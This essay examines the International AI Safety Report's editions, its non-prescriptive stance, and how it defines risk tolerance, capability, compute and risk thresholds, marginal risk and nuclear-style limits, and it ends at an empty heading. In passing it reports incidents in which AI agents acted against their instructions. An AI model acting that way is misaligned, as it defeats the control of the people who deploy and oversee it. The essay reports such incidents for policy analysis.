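# Risk thresholds and the evidence dilemma in the International AI Safety Report

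## What the Report is and why it recommends no policy

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review, written for governments, of the scientific evidence on what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they bring, and what methods exist for managing those risks. Delegations at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, agreed to support such a review, and the UK government commissioned it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it from the start.

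The Report has appeared in three editions. The Interim Report is Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The 2025 Report, the first full edition, is Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The 2026 Report, the second full edition, is by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Each informed one of the summits that followed Bletchley.

| Edition | Published | Experts | Who nominated the advisory panel | Summit |
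|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Seoul |
| 2025 Report | January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Paris |
| 2026 Report | February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Delhi |

A yearly edition was too slow for the field. The 2025 Report covered evidence published before 5 December 2024. In the weeks before its release, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were strong enough for Bengio to add a note at the front. Later that year the team began issuing shorter "Key Updates". According to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the first came out on 15 October 2025 and the second on 25 November. The October update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards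 and risk management.

No third update seems to have followed the 2026 Report. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page on the October update, *First key update* (2025), still referred to only two updates when the department revised it in June 2026. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on much the same subject on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The 2026 Report has a narrower scope than the 2025 Report, partly to complement the UN panel's work. It covers only "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 Report covered.

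### General-purpose AI and risk

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. The definition covers both models and systems. A model is the mathematical core, such as GPT-4, and a system is the product that a company builds around it, such as the ChatGPT app. A model that handles only text can qualify if its range of tasks is broad enough. So can AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of many kinds of biological molecule and which researchers can apply to several problems. A chess program does not qualify. The Interim Report calls general-purpose AI a much weaker concept than "artificial general intelligence", a hypothetical AI that would match or surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

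The 2026 Report's glossary defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and the Interim Report's glossary uses nearly the same wording. Neither gives a formula for combining the two, so a common but mild harm and a very unlikely disaster can both rank as serious risks. How they compare depends on how one weighs probability against severity. The definition also sets no level at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

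### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

The figure of "over 100" experts for the 2026 Report includes advisers and panel members. Just over 30 people write the text, under the Chair, two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl) and three chapter leads. Outside specialists read early drafts. The Expert Advisory Panel, senior academic advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then review a consolidated draft. Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members. The writers and the Chair consider the comments and take them up "where appropriate". No reviewer has a veto, and the Chair is ultimately responsible for the text.

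The UK government plays a larger part in the Report than any other state. It provides a secretariat inside its AI Security Institute and publishes the Report under Crown copyright. Bengio wrote in the 2024 and 2025 forewords that it mattered to him that the government had agreed to the scientists' complete independence.

The team took no input from the private sector for the Interim Report, to avoid conflicts of interest. Bengio then opened the process to companies, reasoning that they drive most advances in AI and also contribute research on its risks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2025 Report, and OpenAI joined them for the 2026 Report. These companies would be among the first affected by any regulation, so their involvement is another reason for the writers to separate evidence carefully from advice.

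The panel's role has changed more than its membership. In 2024 the Chair and the secretariat worked to reach consensus among panel members on the content, and a member who still disagreed could have the disagreement printed. By mid-2025 the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members* (2025) described a panel that advises the Chair and whose members promote the findings in their own countries. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025) added that the panel "provided technical feedback only". The 2026 Report repeats this and states that neither the Report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. Neither full edition has a section for differing views.

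This makes it easier for a government to take part, because its nominee comments on a scientific draft without committing the government to anything. It also makes the list of countries weaker evidence of agreement. The 2026 Report describes "a high degree of convergence" on core findings among its contributors, not among governments, and a minister who dislikes a finding can truthfully say that the government never approved it.

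### The rule against recommendations

The introduction to the 2025 Report states the rule most fully. The Report aims to be highly relevant to AI policy but "not in any way prescriptive", and it does not comment on which policies would be appropriate. Policymakers have to balance the opportunities against the risks and choose how much caution to show towards risks that remain ambiguous.

The Report recommends no policy partly because researchers can try to estimate how likely and how bad a harm would be, but whether a society should accept that harm in return for the benefits depends on what the society values. The 2026 Report adds a diplomatic reason in its conclusion, which is that a common scientific foundation lets policymakers in different jurisdictions act on their own communities' values and needs. There is probably also a practical reason, since contributors who disagree about how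 large a risk is are unlikely to agree on a law against it. In 2024 and 2025 they declared that they continued to disagree on questions "minor and major".

The rule still allows the Report to discuss policy questions. The 2026 section on societal resilience, for example, notes that AI developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create and have limited incentives to pay for protective measures. An economist would normally go on to propose liability rules, a levy or a subsidy. The Report instead says that policymakers face questions about whether and how to shift incentives and how much governments should pay. Much of the Report follows this pattern, setting out an argument but stopping before the recommendation.

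The rule against recommending policy does not apply to the forewords. In his 2026 foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, praised dangerous-capability thresholds and insisted that gaps in risk management "must be addressed alongside innovation".

### The precautionary principle in the Interim Report

One sentence in the conclusion of the 2024 Interim Report is hard to reconcile with all this. After observing that the impact of general-purpose AI is likely to be profound and that progress might stay rapid, it states that "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to broker consensus" and to commit resources to understanding and addressing the risks. The precautionary principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no good reason to put off measures against a serious threat. It is a principle for action, and governments disagree about how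 far to follow it.

The introduction to the same document leaves the appropriate level of caution to policymakers, in almost the words of the 2025 edition, but the conclusion partly answers the question by asking for talks and research money. These are modest requests. They include no law, ban or licence, and few governments at Seoul would have objected to them. Still, deciding to spend public money on one uncertain danger ahead of others is a policy choice, and the principle the writers cite for it is contested.

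The 2025 conclusion drops the precautionary principle but keeps most of the 2024 sentence, which now ends in "an urgent need to work towards international agreement" and to put resources into the risks. If anything, this asks for more, since an agreement between states is firmer than a consensus. The argument is weaker, though, because the 2025 edition no longer states the premise that led from "the impact may be profound" to "there is an urgent need". A reader who rejects precaution can no longer see exactly where to disagree. Both editions close with the same two sentences, which say that the stakes are high and that the experts look forward to continuing the effort.

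The demand is also gone from the 2026 conclusion, which makes the third edition the first to follow in its conclusion the rule announced in the first edition's introduction. The Report says there that it "is not prescriptive about what should be done", that choices by developers, governments, institutions and communities will shape the technology, and that a shared understanding helps make those choices well informed. The last sentence says that part of the Report's value is the example of collaboration it sets.

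### An Irish objection and an American absence

A report that recommends no policy can still influence its readers through its tone. Ciarán Seoighe, then of Science Foundation Ireland, raised this concern and was the only one of the 32 panel members to have an objection printed in the Interim Report. He found the general tone "excessively negative". He granted that the Interim Report says the future of AI is not predetermined, but he thought its language could leave the impression that the outlook for humanity is bleak whatever anyone does, and that policymakers might then take less notice. He also asked for later editions to cover effects on education, democratic processes and the information ecosystem, the range of regulatory approaches, and assessments of fundamental rights, whose absence he called a significant omission.

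One objection in 32 is weak evidence that the tone was wrong, and Seoighe stayed on the panel for the next edition. The 2025 Report did add a sentence near the front saying that most of the time, in most applications, AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. His other complaint has held up better, because the 2026 Report narrowed its scope to frontier risks and moved away from several of the social questions he wanted included. Such a choice affects what governments worry about as surely as a recommendation would.

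Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce represented the United States on the panel for the first two editions. The United States is absent in 2026, the only country to have dropped out. The 2026 Report does not highlight this, and its phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" is accurate only because it counts the EU, the OECD and the UN. A summary on Bengio's website, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), puts the number of countries at 29.

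When the Report was published, Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. Nobody has established why, and the Department of Commerce did not answer press questions. The US may have objected to the content, or it may have been retreating from international bodies in general; in January 2026 it had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Later reporting fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it. In June, Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) described an administration opposed to working with international governing bodies on any AI framework, but still talking with allies.

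The Report contains no such framework, so the rule against prescription was evidently not enough to keep the US in. The second Key Update already carried the disclaimer about technical feedback in November 2025, when the panel still officially had 30 countries, so the disclaimer does not look like a response to the refusal. The practical loss is limited, because researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Harvard helped write the 2026 Report and the leading American developers reviewed it. But the US government, which has the most direct authority over those developers, no longer backs this shared account of the evidence.

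### The Chair's own position

Bengio does recommend policy when he speaks for himself. In September 2026 he addressed the UN Security Council after a run of incidents in which AI agents had acted against their instructions. He told it, "We must act now to correct the trajectory", according to the text he published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026). He argued that nobody should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers must show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy. He wanted states to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance.

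Bengio conceded that the future "remains uncertain and debated". The Report leaves policymakers to decide how cautious to be in the face of that uncertainty. Bengio himself puts the burden of proof on the companies. The 2026 Report does not finish its argument about developers' incentives, and compulsory insurance is one possible conclusion to it.

Each edition carries a disclaimer. In 2024 and 2025, the wording was that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair", any individual contributor or any supporting government. The 2026 edition has "does not necessarily represent", which is more careful, since Bengio presumably agrees with much of what he oversaw. Given this disclaimer, nobody can fairly cite the Report as support for licensing, or the speech as a finding of a hundred experts. Bengio also did not mention the Report to the Council.

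The disclaimer cannot settle whether the Chair's convictions influence the text, because according to its next sentence he has ultimate responsibility for the Report and oversaw it from beginning to end. There is some evidence against a strong influence. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists well known for doubting catastrophic forecasts, have been among the writers and the senior advisers, and the text became more reserved over the same years in which the Chair was calling for action. A subtler influence, on which risks get a chapter and how a finding is worded, would be much harder to rule out. The 2026 conclusion, for instance, describes current risk management techniques as "improving but insufficient", a judgment that requires some idea of how much risk is tolerable.

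## What the Report means by risk tolerance and risk thresholds

To call a technique "insufficient", one needs some standard for how much risk may remain. The 2025 Report sets out the vocabulary for such a standard in its overview of risk management, which has five stages. An organisation first identifies risks and then assesses how likely and how severe they are. In the third stage, risk evaluation, it compares the results with its criteria and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Mitigation follows, and governance connects the whole process to the organisation's strategy. (AI researchers also call the testing of a model an "evaluation", but in this scheme such tests belong to risk assessment.)

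Risk tolerance and risk thresholds are both part of the risk evaluation stage. Risk tolerance is "the level of risk an organisation is willing to take on". A risk threshold is a numerical or verbal limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risks and triggers particular measures when a system exceeds it. A company can have a tolerance without stating it, because its releases show what risk it accepted, but a threshold has to exist before a system can exceed it.

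Tolerance also affects what a company finds out. Nobody can test general-purpose AI for every possible capability. According to the 2025 Report, organisations therefore prioritise the capabilities most likely to cause harm beyond their tolerance. A company with a high tolerance will probably test for fewer capabilities and so know less about the risks it has accepted.

Neither definition specifies a level. The key findings of the 2025 Report list "What are sensible risk thresholds to trigger mitigations?" among the questions on which researchers broadly agree that progress would help. The list also includes technical questions, such as how AI models work internally, but the question about thresholds is only partly technical, since the choice of a level also depends on values.

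### Two senses of "risk threshold"

The 2025 Report uses "risk threshold" in two senses without pointing this out. It defines the term broadly, as any limit that triggers action, whether the limit concerns a model's capabilities, impact, reach or compute. A few paragraphs later, it treats risk thresholds as one kind of threshold, alongside capability thresholds and compute thresholds. A limit on training compute therefore fits the Report's definition of a risk threshold, but the later discussion puts it in a separate category.

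The narrow sense goes back to Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated level of risk, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. Its example is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. A limit on what a model can do is a capability threshold, even if a developer calls it a risk threshold, as the paper notes OpenAI had done.

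The 2025 Report describes narrow risk thresholds as limits that "try to estimate the level of risk directly", which conflates the threshold with the estimate. Somebody has to estimate the risk and compare it with the threshold, so the scheme can fail because the threshold is set at the wrong level or because the estimate is wrong.

### Capability, compute and estimated risk

| Threshold | What it limits | When the value is available | How it can fail |
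|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Computation used to train a model | Before training, as a forecast | Models with equal training compute can differ widely in capability and risk |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do | Once there is a model to test | It leaves out who would misuse the model and how well society can defend itself |
| Risk threshold (narrow sense) | Estimated likelihood and severity of harm | Once somebody has modelled the path from capability to harm | The estimate may be too uncertain to compare with the limit |

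The 2025 Report calls compute an unreliable proxy for risk, although it is easy to measure, relates to many risks and can be known long before any harm could occur. In its discussion of institutional challenges, the 2026 Report adds that a limit on training compute does not account for the performance developers can now gain by using more computation when a model answers a question. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter to identify models for closer examination. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way, with a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

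Capability thresholds are closer to the harm. The 2025 Report cites one company's promise to add layers of defence once a model can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining weapons of mass destruction. Tests can give some evidence of whether a model can do this. But capability is only one "key risk indicator" among several, and the 2025 Report states that a capability assessment is not a full risk assessment. The danger also depends on how many people want such weapons, what else they would need and how well prepared their targets are. A capability threshold can therefore be too strict or too lenient. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. The Interim Report left open whether staying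 within a set of capability thresholds keeps risk acceptable.

A limit on estimated risk addresses this directly and allows comparison between dangers. If a company states its limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons in expected deaths or dollars of damage, it can see whether it accepts the same level of risk from both. Two capability thresholds may look equally strict but permit very different amounts of harm.

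Such a number means little, however, unless we know which hazards and what time period it covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches. Regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The new limit is about as strict as the old ones, which added up to 90 in a million, even though the figure is more than three times as large. As for the time period, a limit on harm within twelve months of a model's release would miss harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to build.

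Koessler and colleagues concluded that companies should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. This approach is sensible as long as somebody can translate one kind of threshold into the other.

### Translating between thresholds

That translation came up at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together AI developers, researchers, EU officials and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's account of the meeting, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (which shares its main title with the 2024 paper), reports that several participants found it hard to translate between thresholds at different levels of abstraction, such as risk and capability. This difficulty can affect whether a threshold is valid. Uncertainty about how to model risk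 had also led developers to set their thresholds in different ways. The account adds that these terms have no universally accepted definition, so the Report's double usage is not unusual.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares company thresholds that are defined in different terms. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to additional expected harm at severe scale, while OpenAI's "High" threshold refers to what a model can do, such as automating an attack from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. To compare the two, an auditor would have to convert test results into expected harm, with a separate conversion for each way of releasing the model, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

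Anterola and colleagues found this workable for cyberattacks, though with a lot of uncertainty. For biological risk, they found the evidence too limited to support any numerical minimum standard. Participants in Paris had similarly advised against applying one standard to every domain, because cybercrime is an established problem while the risks of autonomous AI are newer.

### Why the numbers are weak

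An invented example shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose that terrorists attempt a certain kind of biological attack 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. One attempt in a hundred succeeds, and a success kills 10,000 people. Expected deaths are then

0.1 attempts a year × 1% success × 10,000 deaths = 10 deaths a year.

Now a developer builds a model that would raise the success rate to 3% and expected deaths to 30 a year. If the risk threshold is 20 expected deaths a year, the developer is not allowed to release the model without further safeguards.

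The method works well up to this point, but nobody has counted the attempts. Suppose analysts can say only that there are between 0.01 and 1 a year. The estimate with the new model then ranges from 3 to 300 deaths a year. The limit of 20 falls within that range, so analysts cannot tell whether the risk exceeds it.

The calculation has the same form as the one Anterola and colleagues use, in which expected harm is the number of attempts times the probability of success times the harm per success. Their figures for cybercrime come from far better data than anyone has on biological attacks, but the ranges are still wide. They start from an estimate of about $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, a tenfold spread even before accounting for AI. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Most of the other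 inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, offered as illustrations.

The success rate is also hard to estimate. An attack on a company network has several stages, and all of them must succeed, so the model multiplies their probabilities. If the estimates for five stages are each off by a factor of two in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 32.

The 2025 Report finds no fully validated, systematic way to assess the likelihood and severity of harms from general-purpose AI. One reason it gives is that model tests yield reliable risk estimates only when combined with strong assumptions about how people will use the model, which are hard to justify for a technology with so many uses. In the example, tests might establish the increase from 1% to 3% but not the number of attempts. Koessler and colleagues add that companies know what their models can do, while governments hold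 the intelligence on who might attack. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) attributes the uncertainty to this division of knowledge and to the lack of historical data, and predicts that the uncertainty will persist as long as developers build AI the way they do now.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) makes a more radical objection. The example concerns how often one kind of attack happens, but the paper argues that for the most advanced AI, nobody can list all the relevant events, and that without such a list probabilities lose much of their meaning. This seems right about the total risk from a model. The objection is weaker against an estimate for a single known danger, such as ransomware, which is the kind of estimate Anterola and colleagues make. A limit on one known danger is still useful, provided nobody mistakes it for a limit on total risk.

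*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response from the field of system safety to the 2025 Report, calls the absence of quantitative estimates unsurprising and argues that it should alarm policymakers. It proposes framing safety differently, and the 2025 Report itself recommends a system safety approach, which looks at how hardware, software, organisations and people interact. This approach may well find hazards that a formula would miss, but it does not determine how much of the remaining risk to accept, so some limit is still needed.

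### What an uncertain estimate is still good for

The Interim Report judged the methods "too nascent" for good quantitative analysis. It suggested, however, that even estimates too uncertain to rely on could help inform important decisions, make assumptions clear and check other decision procedures, such as those based on capabilities.

The invented example supports this, because the model triples the expected deaths whatever the number of attempts. One can also reverse the calculation to find how many attempts would bring the total to exactly 20. With a success rate of 3%, the answer is about 0.067 a year, or one attempt every fifteen years. Decision-makers who cannot agree on whether the model is too dangerous can at least see that they disagree about whether serious attempts happen more or less often than that.

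Running the same calculation in reverse gives a capability threshold. At 0.1 attempts a year, the limit of 20 deaths allows a success rate of up to 2%, so the developer should add safeguards before its models raise attackers' success rate above 2%. But if the number of attempts may be anywhere from 0.01 to 1 a year, the allowed success rate ranges from 20% down to 0.2%. Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds therefore doesn't remove the uncertainty. This is presumably why Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds rather than determine them.

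Later work has made a similar case. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which draws on human experts and experiments with using language models to simulate experts, argues that published numbers let specialists find exactly where they disagree. Its companion, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), points out that a number can also be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no effect, researchers know to review the model. They can't make this check when a company only calls a risk "moderate".

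Using numbers also has drawbacks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little research on how to estimate the risks of frontier AI, and warns of "premature closure around simplified risk scores". Some harms, such as discrimination, are very hard to express as a score. Developers who want to release a model also have an incentive to make their estimates low. In the example, the developer need only argue for 0.05 attempts a year instead of 0.1. Expected deaths then fall from 30 to 15, which is under the limit, and nobody could show that the lower figure is wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies give each step to a different assessor, which would make the total harder to manipulate.

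The 2025 Report keeps the Interim Report's comparison with nuclear power, where regulators set numerical limits, but unfortunately drops the remark about the uses of uncertain estimates. That remark was a good answer to anyone who concludes that, because the numbers are weak, there should be none. Some participants in Paris offered another answer, pointing out that the nuclear industry was still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

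### Marginal risk and the boiling frog

Marginal risk is the risk that a new model adds, and it can be estimated without estimating the whole risk. The 2025 Report discusses it in its section on open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model has learned in training) anyone can download. The Report says that by January 2025 there was high-level consensus on judging the risks of openness in this way. The measure is useful for deciding what to restrict. In early studies of the chatbots of 2023, people with internet access alone found information on biological weapons at similar rates to people who also had AI, so banning those chatbots would have achieved little. But openly released image generators led to a significant increase in sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

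But a comparison with what already exists is less reliable if that baseline keeps changing. Developers may add a little risk with each release until they release something unacceptably dangerous. The 2025 Report calls this the "boiling frog" scenario, after the fable of a frog that stays in slowly heating water. Companies or regulators must therefore first set a stable level of tolerable risk and compare marginal risk with that.

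Increases in risk compound like interest, so if each of fifteen releases adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, the risk slightly more than doubles (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08). In the invented example, expected deaths would start at 10 a year, reach 19.8 after the fourteenth release and exceed the limit of 20 after the fifteenth. A rule that forbids any release from adding more than 10% would have allowed all fifteen.

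Stating the increase in absolute terms, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, helps only a little. They recommend it with good reason, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. But the largest single step in the example adds slightly less than one expected death a year, so a rule of "at most one extra death per release" would not have stopped any release either.

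How large an increase in risk appears depends on the baseline. Koessler and colleagues ask whether the baseline should include today's AI systems and, if so, whether it should include a company's own systems or only those of its competitors. Including systems that competitors are likely to release would be worse than including only existing ones, because each company could then justify its own recklessness by the recklessness it expects of the others. A baseline of a world without AI would show that the fifteen small steps together double the risk, but it probably gets harder to estimate each year because nobody can observe that world.

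The boiling-frog argument describes a possibility, and the 2025 Report offers no evidence that risks have built up in this way. Society may improve its defences in the meantime, which the 2025 Report says could keep marginal risk low while models grow more capable. If defences keep pace, a fixed limit will barely constrain developers, because no release will reach it. Otherwise, the limit matters a great deal, especially for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. The main difficulty with a fixed limit is that it requires an estimate of total risk, whereas marginal risk was appealing because it seemed not to need one.

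### What changed in the 2026 Report

The 2026 Report merges risk assessment and risk evaluation into one component, "risk analysis and evaluation", leaving four components instead of five stages. It defines a risk threshold almost as before, but the entry now also covers "risk tiers", the graded levels into which many developers sort their models. The section no longer compares capability, compute and narrow risk thresholds. The narrow sense now appears mainly in a remark that company safety frameworks, unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no "explicit quantitative risk thresholds". The section also drops the statement that a capability assessment is not a full risk assessment, which is a loss because the frameworks the 2026 Report goes on to describe rely heavily on capabilities.

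The 2026 Report moves modestly toward quantifying risk. It now lists probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods behind the numerical limits in nuclear safety, among its techniques and notes that researchers have adapted it to advanced AI. It still includes measuring the severity and prevalence of emerging risks among the gaps in the evidence.

In its discussion of mitigation, the 2026 Report asks about sensible thresholds more directly than before: "what is the acceptable level of risk?" It gives no answer, in keeping with the rule against recommendations, but notes that acceptable thresholds may vary between regions. Company policies have begun to state criteria for accepting a risk, but there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision before release.

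The entry on risk tolerance has changed most. It now states that companies often set their tolerance implicitly, through their policies and practices, and that some describe it in terms of marginal risk. In 2025, marginal risk was a quantity to compare with a tolerable level, but these companies use it to state the tolerable level itself. The entry omits the earlier boiling-frog warning against doing this.

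## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The 2025 Report observes that AI developers and deployers (the companies that build AI into products and services) often set their own risk tolerance. It adds that policymakers can offer guidance and restrict risks that are unacceptable to individuals and society. Following its rule against recommendations, it does not say where the companies' discretion should end.

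The definition of risk tolerance as the level of risk "an organisation is willing to take on" suits a bank deciding how many bad loans it can survive, because the bank bears most of the loss. It suits AI less well. In the invented example from the previous section, a new model raises expected deaths from biological attacks from 10 to 30 a year. The developer may be willing to accept that increase, but almost none of the people who would die work for the developer. The definition doesn't address whether those people would accept the risk or whether they share in the benefits.

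The Interim Report calls "risk" and "safety" contentious concepts, since one might ask "safe to whom?", and notes that people may disagree about how undesirable an outcome is. The 2025 Report repeats the question of whose safety is at stake and adds that risk management "cannot be left in the hands of the scientific community alone". It says affected communities should take part, but that power differences make this hard.

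These remarks are about finding and assessing risks, though. Some researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in their training data, and speakers of those languages could well notice a hazard that a developer has missed. Letting them refuse the risk is a further step. That decision is part of risk evaluation, and the 2025 Report's definition of risk evaluation still refers only to the organisation.

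### The nuclear comparison

Both editions describe nuclear power, an industry that divides the work differently. A regulator sets a numerical limit on risk, and the operator estimates the risk from its reactor and has to stay below the limit. The estimate comes from a probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or an earthquake, trace the failures that could follow, and estimate how often each sequence would occur. They then add up the frequencies of the sequences that end in the same kind of harm.

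The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) describes two levels of this work in *REGDOC-2.5.2, Design of Reactor Facilities, Version 2*. The first level gives the frequency of serious damage to the reactor core. The second follows the radioactive material through the containment building and gives the frequency of releases to the environment. If core damage is expected once in 100,000 years of operation, and the containment fails in one in ten such accidents, a release is expected once in a million years.

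The Interim Report also uses the figure of one in a million. It states in a footnote that operators must keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below that figure, but it gives no time period, which makes the limit hard to interpret. If a reactor runs for forty years, a limit of one in a million over its lifetime is forty times stricter than the same limit for each year.

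The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) includes the missing unit. Hossein Nourbakhsh wrote this history for the committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety. In its 1986 policy statement, the NRC proposed that a large release should happen less than once in 1,000,000 "per year of reactor operation". A hundred reactors running for forty years add up to 4,000 reactor-years, so at exactly that frequency, the chance of at least one large release would be about 0.4%, or one in 250.

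The footnote also wrongly treats the American figure as a mandate, when it is a guideline. The Commission said its goals and guidelines were not meant to be the sole basis for licensing decisions, and in 1990 it added that the estimates were still too uncertain for numerical objectives to become licensing requirements. The guideline also covers only "large" releases, and the Commission never settled on a definition of that term. Its staff found that any definition tied to one in a million would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to serve, and in June 1993 the Commission let them stop working on one. According to *Risk Metrics for Operating New Reactors* (2009), a white paper from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, each company designing new reactors then supplied its own definition.

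Canada's rules are closer to what the Interim Report describes. For new water-cooled reactors, the CNSC requires a probabilistic assessment and sets a binding limit of one in a million per reactor-year. This limit, too, covers only large releases, those that would require long-term relocation or that exceed a stated quantity of radioactive caesium. The limit is ten times higher for smaller releases that would require temporary evacuation. The 2025 Report no longer gives the one-in-a-million figure.

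The Interim Report identifies a key advantage of the nuclear approach: a body answerable to the public decides how much risk to accept and states it in a form that ordinary people and outside experts can follow. In the American goals, for example, the Commission began with the principle that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant, then put numbers on it. For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of a prompt death in a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Both limits are based on the risks that neighbours already face, regardless of how much risk the operator is willing to take.

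Experts could not have derived these numbers from data alone. The NRC history calls setting such criteria a "predominantly social and political task". The advisory committee's first proposal, in 1980, used coal as a yardstick and estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. It also proposed giving more weight to rare accidents that kill many people at once than to many accidents that kill one or two. People can argue for or against this weighting, but no measurement can show that it is correct. Industry groups made their own proposals, and the Commission tried out a first version for two years before adopting the final one.

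The 2025 Report says that this approach is not yet typical for general-purpose AI "due to numerous quantification challenges". That is a fair explanation for the lack of numerical limits, but a poor one for why companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Congress gave a public agency authority over reactor safety in 1954, although nobody had a method for quantifying the risk from a commercial reactor until 1975. In those two decades, the agency still decided which reactors could operate, relying on cautious assumptions about hypothetical accidents and on several layers of protection. However, it never stated how much risk it was accepting, so the public could not check its judgment.

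### A survey of experts

The most direct evidence of what specialists want is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford. The researchers invited 379 experts, most of them from the OECD's network of AI advisers, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Academia, government, business and civil society each accounted for between a fifth and about a quarter of the respondents. Nearly a third of respondents lived in the United States.

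The respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Five of the statements were about who should set thresholds, and 126 to 128 respondents answered each one.

| Who should set thresholds | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders, including governments, companies, academia, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
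| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The last of these had the lowest mean rating of all 98 statements. Respondents also rejected the compromise of letting companies set thresholds until governments are ready. The survey's example of the joint option was for governments to set outer bounds and companies to choose individual thresholds within them, which is close to the division of labour in the 2025 Report. Respondents were neutral about it on average, but a mean near zero could reflect a split rather than widespread indifference.

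The popularity of stakeholder panels is harder to interpret, because an option that includes everybody is easy to agree with and the statement does not settle who decides if the panel cannot agree. The American nuclear regulator consulted an expert committee and the industry for years before it made the decision itself. None of the five options describes that arrangement well. "Governments alone" might seem closest, and respondents mildly rejected it, but many who wanted panels might have been content with the nuclear arrangement.

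Respondents valued input from researchers most (1.43) and from the general public least (0.66). They valued input from AI companies (1.12) slightly more than input from the people most affected by the risks (1.04). Some cautioned that people without technical knowledge may have little to contribute. That concern is reasonable when estimating risks but weaker when deciding which risks to accept, because a person can judge whether a 0.1% increase in the risk of accidental death is tolerable without knowing how a reactor works. However, someone must first express the risk in such terms, and nobody can yet do this reliably for AI.

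Schuett and colleagues point out that they never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so the questions may have implied that thresholds are suitable. They also ran a public consultation, but only 45 people responded. The survey is good evidence that people who advise governments on AI did not want companies to set the limits alone, but it provides little evidence of what the wider public would accept.

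### Company frameworks and new laws

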